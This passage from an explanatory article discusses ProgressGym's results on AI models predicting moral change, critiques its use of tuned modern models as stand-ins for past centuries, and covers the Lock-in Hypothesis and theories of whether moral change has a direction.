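#### The results

The researchers combined each method with two standard ways of training on preferences. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), which talkie's makers also used. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to predict people's ratings and then rewards the main model for answers that should rate highly. They ran the tests only with the smaller models:

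| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| Lifelong, independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 | – | – |
| First-order, iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 | failed | 36.54 |
| First-order, independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 | – | – |
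| Second-order, iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 | failed | 38.96 |
| Second-order, independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 | – | – |

"Failed" means the training destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions, and a dash means the researchers skipped the test. The same kind of breakdown probably explains the lowest scores with RLHF, because a round without usable answers counted as zero.

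With DPO, where the training was stable, forecasting did not help the model predict later values. The plain lifelong method scored highest on PG-Predict, and the second-order method scored lowest. The six methods ranked in almost the same order on PG-Follow and PG-Predict, which suggests that the two tasks measure nearly the same thing. Forecasting did better on PG-Coevolve, where the second-order method scored highest, slightly ahead of the lifelong method with RLHF.

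The best score on PG-Follow corresponds to an average similarity of 0.88. Models with about this similarity can still disagree on most dimensions, as the two invented models did on two out of three. The results include no score for a model that was never updated, so they don't show how much the updates contributed to the 0.88. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and far from conclusive.

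### Why a tuned modern model makes a weak test

The main problem with ProgressGym is that its stand-ins for people of past centuries are tuned versions of Llama 3, which had already learned from present-day text. Tuning doesn't erase what it learned. The AI model in the tests has also learned from modern text, so when it "predicts" the morals of the nineteenth century, it may just be returning to values it learned from that text.

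The old texts were also partly modern, because Qiu and colleagues corrected scanning errors by passing the texts through a small present-day model, Mistral-7B, with instructions to put old English and foreign languages into modern English. A modern paraphrase can easily soften a harsh judgement or replace an obsolete moral idea with a familiar one.

In one published sample, the thirteenth-century model answered a question about God and the king with "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A thirteenth-century cleric would hardly have described this belief from the outside, as one held in many monarchies. The researchers' comparison of the models gives similar evidence. The worldview scores grew less alike as the centuries grew further apart, with some exceptions, but the scores on the moral foundations stayed similar throughout. Qiu and colleagues suggest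 that basic morality may have been stable. They also concede that their models seem limited in how well they reflect historical trends in values, which is at least as likely an explanation.

Other experiments suggest that tuning can imitate a period without fully reproducing it. Underwood and colleagues (2025) asked experts whether a modern model's answers could have come from a writer of 1914. The experts accepted 48% of the answers before tuning and 80% afterwards. But they could still often pick out the real passage in a direct comparison, and Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches and found that models trained from scratch followed the divisions between periods more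 closely than tuned ones.

Replacing ProgressGym's models with period-restricted ones would therefore be a clear improvement, and developers have built several since 2025 that could serve as a start. They could not replace all nine, because too little English text survives from almost every century before the eighteenth to train a useful model. A shorter series with cutoffs from about 1800 onward might be possible, though each model would still mix together everything written before its cutoff.

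### Can models hold moral change back?

The lead researcher on ProgressGym has since moved from predicting moral change to studying whether models could stop it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to users with an air of authority, and then learns the strengthened beliefs.

They show how this could go wrong with a mathematical model of $N - 1$ people and one AI, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements of it. The AI combines what everybody believes and tells them the result. People treat this as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group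 becomes ever more confident in a false answer if

$$(N - 1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. Below the threshold, new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth.

Even a popular chatbot's millions of users may not be enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger. In the model, the AI also has no information of its own, and nobody checks its claims against other sources. The mathematics therefore shows only that lock-in is possible.

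The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on topics from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised what they all believed. On one topic, the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the opinions started in two camps and ended in a tight cluster after 200 rounds. In real conversations with chatbots, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases the range grew over time. A new version may also attract different users or tasks, so the drops are only suggestive.

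If the loop is real, it weakens the comparison between our era and 1930 in a worrying way. Readers in 1930 got their moral opinions from many books, newspapers and neighbours, and the critics among them helped change the majority's mind. If a few models supplied a large share of moral advice and kept learning from the people they advised, later generations might never correct our errors or even see them as errors.

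### Does moral change have a direction?

A developer who wanted to build a model ahead of its time would need to know how moral views will change. Schwitzgebel imagines that a culture's values vary along 26 scales from −1 to +1, for example from favouring one's own race to treating racial equality as a great good, and he describes two theories of how they change. According to the Random Walk Theory, each value drifts up and down by chance, and we approve of the present because we happen to live in it. According to the Arc of History Theory, values tend to move slowly, and with setbacks, towards the ones that are objectively best.

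If the best value on some scale is +0.8, the Arc of History Theory predicts that cultures near +0.8 will tend to stay there and cultures starting at −0.6 will gradually climb. If values instead follow a random walk, no position will be hard to leave, and trends will be temporary and run in both directions. Schwitzgebel proposes testing the two theories with a survey of moral values across many cultures and several centuries or even millennia. Researchers would check, for instance, whether societies that come to value democratic representation tend to keep valuing it, and whether sexual norms have relaxed everywhere or alternately loosen and tighten.

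The trends measured so far can't settle the matter, because most come from English-language books of the last two centuries, and a single culture can drift in one direction for that long by chance. Comparing several cultures would be a much stronger test. If the direction of change on some scale were a coin toss, ten independent cultures would all move the same way only about once in 500 cases. But cultures are rarely independent. Many abolished slavery under pressure from Britain or after contact with foreign reformers, so a worldwide trend may reflect the influence of a few powerful countries. The comparison would also need evidence about the values of societies that left few texts.

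Even a clear pattern of moral change would not show that the values it leads to are good. People may keep a value because it is true, because it suits rich societies, or because those who hold it control the schools.

The two theories also favour different forecasting methods. If values follow a random walk, the present century's values are the best forecast for the next century, and this is the forecast ProgressGym's lifelong methods use. If values converge on a fixed point, a forecast should rise towards that point and then level off, whereas a straight-line forecast would overshoot it. The lifelong methods did better on PG-Predict with DPO, which fits the random walk, but the historical models are too modern for this to be more than a hint. Neither forecast could anticipate a moral idea that nobody has had yet, though Qiu and colleagues regard new concepts as a main force in past moral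 progress. Their questionnaire had to leave such concepts out because it used the same questions for every century.
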